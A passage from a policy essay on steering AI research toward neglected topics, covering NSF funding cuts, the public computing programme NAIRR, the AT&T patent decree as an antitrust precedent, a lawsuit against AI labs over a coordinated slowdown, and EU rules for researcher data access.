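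Public money can also move toward commercial aims. In 2022 Congress authorised $20 billion over five years for a new NSF directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, and $61 billion for the rest of the agency. Most of the extra money never came. Joel Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the NSF's research account was about $7.2 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Within that account, the new directorate's budget rose by 46% over the period, while the six older research directorates, including the one for computer science, together lost 16%. Funding for social science fell by 40%.

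The new directorate accounts for only about a third of what the older ones lost, so it isn't the main reason for the cuts. The law also directed 41% of its 2025 budget to small businesses, which supports competition. But AI companies have little reason to study how their products affect people's work, friendships and schooling, and social scientists are among the people best able to do it. By Widder's figures, the government cut the budget that funds social scientists more than any other he lists, so topics that companies neglect can lose public money too.

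### Public computing beside company budgets

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme meant to give academics the computing power they lack. The NSF launched a pilot in 2024, and it has since supported more than 800 projects, with more than 25 companies and non-profits taking part. In September 2026 the agency announced a permanent operations centre, which supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A separate $100 million programme will begin with ten regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

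Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $108 million a day, so the whole hub programme would cover less than one day. Even the commission's $32 billion a year for all federal AI research would be less than Anthropic's current annual rate of spending. The gap will probably widen. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need shared computing and the price of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

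Public computing can't match the companies, then, but much neglected research doesn't require that.

| Neglected research | What it mostly lacks | Would public computing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what happens inside models | Chips to run medium-sized open-weight models | Yes |
| Training models with differential privacy | Thousands of chips for one project | Only if one team got a large share |
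| Loss of skills among heavy chatbot users | Volunteers and months of observation | Hardly |
| Harm in real conversations | The companies' records | No |

Sharing public computing widely makes it harder to support large projects. Suppose a public system had 8,000 chips and gave 800 projects ten each. Google used 2,048 chips to train VaultGemma, its private model, so a similar academic project would take about a quarter of the system and leave about 200 other teams with nothing. A public body would find that hard to defend, while a company can make the same decision quickly. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) notes that universities face the same choice when they ration AI resources among researchers and fields. The people who allocate these resources also influence what gets studied, and they may favour popular topics because more applicants want to study them.

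Giving academics more computing power could also make their work more like the companies'. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that as the gap in computing power grew, purely academic teams became less common in the topics that need the most computing, especially large general-purpose models. If cost drove them away, cheaper computing would bring some of them back to subjects that companies already study. They could still do work there that companies won't, such as checking the companies' claims. Whether they do depends on which projects NAIRR accepts, which can't be judged from a count of 800 projects.

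Like the commission's cloud plan, private partnerships could get researchers used to a few companies' services. Publicly owned machines would avoid that risk but cost the government more.

### Opening AT&T's patents

The best evidence on competition policy comes from an antitrust case the US government brought against AT&T in 1949. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran almost all of the country's long-distance telephone service and made more than 90% of its telephone equipment. The government accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license its patents, and wanted to split off the manufacturing business. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence.

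The two sides settled in 1956 with a *consent decree*, a court order that both accept. Bell had to license all its existing patents for free and could not enter any industry other than telecommunications. The decree released 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell had worked on wartime projects and funded a lot of basic science.

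Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, examined whether other inventors built on Bell's work after the decree. A patent lists the earlier patents it draws on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, the 2020 journal version compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents that Bell didn't own. The decree left Bell's share of the telephone market intact, so the comparison measures little besides the effect of opening the patents.

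In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000. That is only one extra citation for every eight patents, but Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the new inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, older companies by about 6%. We would expect this difference if small firms had found it hardest to get a licence from Bell.

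They found no increase inside the telephone equipment industry, which the government had set out to help. Competitors could use Bell's inventions for free, but Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor might have nobody to sell to.

The decree also changed what Bell studied. Its research moved toward telecommunications, the only business it could still enter, and it built on its own patents somewhat less. So the remedy gave outsiders in many industries more to work with but narrowed the research of the laboratory that had invented the transistor. A similar order today might also narrow a company's research. If Google had been allowed to run only a search engine, it would have had little reason to pay for research on protein structure.

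Corrigan says that, besides the answering machine, Bell kept fibre optic cable and the speakerphone off the market because it feared they would undermine its business, which would be an example of the replacement effect. In the 1930s federal investigators found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. Watzinger and colleagues attribute the unused patents to Bell's unusually broad research, though they are often taken as further evidence that Bell held useful inventions back. Its laboratory studied everything from optics to psychology, so it would have discovered many things that a telephone company couldn't use.

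#### What would the equivalent be for AI?

The decree is the clearest case in which loosening a dominant firm's control led to more research by others. It is better evidence that concentration affects the amount of research than that it affects the direction. Citations don't show whether the new inventors worked on neglected problems. Many probably chose profitable work, as the young semiconductor industry did.

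The remedy would also be hard to copy, because the leading AI companies' advantage comes less from patents than from computing power, data and unpublished know-how. The nearest equivalent would be an order to publish their models' trained parameters. Outsiders could then study the models in detail, but they could also remove the safeguards, and no court could reverse the release. The gain might be small, because Chinese developers already publish strong models without an order.

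Bell had less to lose from the decree than an AI company would from a similar one. Regulators let Bell charge enough to earn a set return on its investments, so it could keep paying for research after giving its patents away. The decree also covered only existing patents, so it came too late to discourage the inventions behind them. OpenAI has no guaranteed return, and if it were forced to give away one model and expected to have to give away the next, it would have less reason to build another.

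The failure inside the telephone industry may be the more useful lesson for AI. A start-up with a good model still has to rent computing from the big cloud companies and reach customers through other firms' phones, browsers and office software. Corrigan's three policy goals are more competition among companies that supply computing, fairer conditions for developers of models and applications, and open distribution channels. The Bell case suggests that fairer conditions for developers would achieve little without open distribution channels.

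Achieving all of these goals would not make an unprofitable topic profitable to study. Twenty AI companies with equal access to customers would still have little reason to study whether their chatbots make people worse at writing.

### When rivals want to cooperate

Competition between AI companies is one of the likely reasons for short safety tests. The companies could agree to slow down, but competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

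On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok) publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all paying subscribers. They claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

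The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among rivals to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object if a company slows down on its own or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

Their argument has some force, because companies could call almost any agreement a safety measure. If the leading laboratories agreed on tests that cost $100 million per model, they would make their products safer and keep out most newcomers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association ban competitive bidding, although the association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

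But the harm to subscribers may be small compared with the risk. Suppose a delay costs 50 million subscribers $20 each, or $1 billion in total. If it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than one percentage point, society gains. However, subscribers would pay for that gain, and a court could measure their loss much more easily than the benefit, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

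Amodei's essay anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government mediate these discussions or "at least enable" them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for its *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies that want to know what the law allows, while an exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

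Much useful cooperation between rivals doesn't involve slowing down. If they share the cost of a security fix, customers get safer software just as quickly. Project Glasswing included Anthropic's rival Google and went ahead without an exemption from competition law. Fear of that law is therefore a more plausible obstacle to a joint slowdown than to joint security research.

A rule that set the same limits for every company would avoid the lawsuit's objection and also bind companies that never signed an agreement. But a government would have to be willing to write it, and the companies that know most about the technology would strongly influence its terms.

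### Letting researchers see company data

Some neglected questions can't be answered without the companies' internal records, and neither grants nor competition policy gives outsiders access to them. The European Union has tried to solve this problem for social media. Its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Researchers must use the data to study risks to society and make their results freely available. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

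Leading journals have published far more on why users share misinformation than on platform design, and the Act should show whether secrecy is the reason. If researchers avoided platform design for lack of data, research on it should start to catch up over the next few years. If it doesn't, company funding or researchers' own interests would be the more likely explanation.

EU law doesn't give researchers the same access to AI developers. The AI Act allows regulators to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and to have experts test the models, but an academic studying whether teenagers become dependent on a chatbot has no right to the data. A chatbot can fall under the Digital Services Act if it works as a search engine with enough European users, but most of what people tell a chatbot has nothing to do with search.

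An access rule for chatbots would face a serious privacy objection, since people tell chatbots things they would never post. Differential privacy could help researchers answer simple questions. With 100 million users, the coin-tossing survey described earlier would be off by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A company could report what share of its users talk to a chatbot for more than three hours a day without exposing anyone. Researchers would need the conversations themselves to study how one person changes over a year. European law entitles people to a copy of their own data, so volunteers can supply their conversations, but they may not be typical users.

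Companies can also resist requests for data. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security, and an AI company could make that claim about nearly everything it holds. Checking researchers' independence would also be hard, since most of the prominent articles about social media that had company ties didn't disclose them.

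Access rules work best when a few companies have most of the users, because a few requests can then cover most use. A threshold of 45 million users would spare small companies the cost of complying, but it would also exempt some that most need outside scrutiny. A company the size of Character.AI, for example, could easily fall below the threshold.
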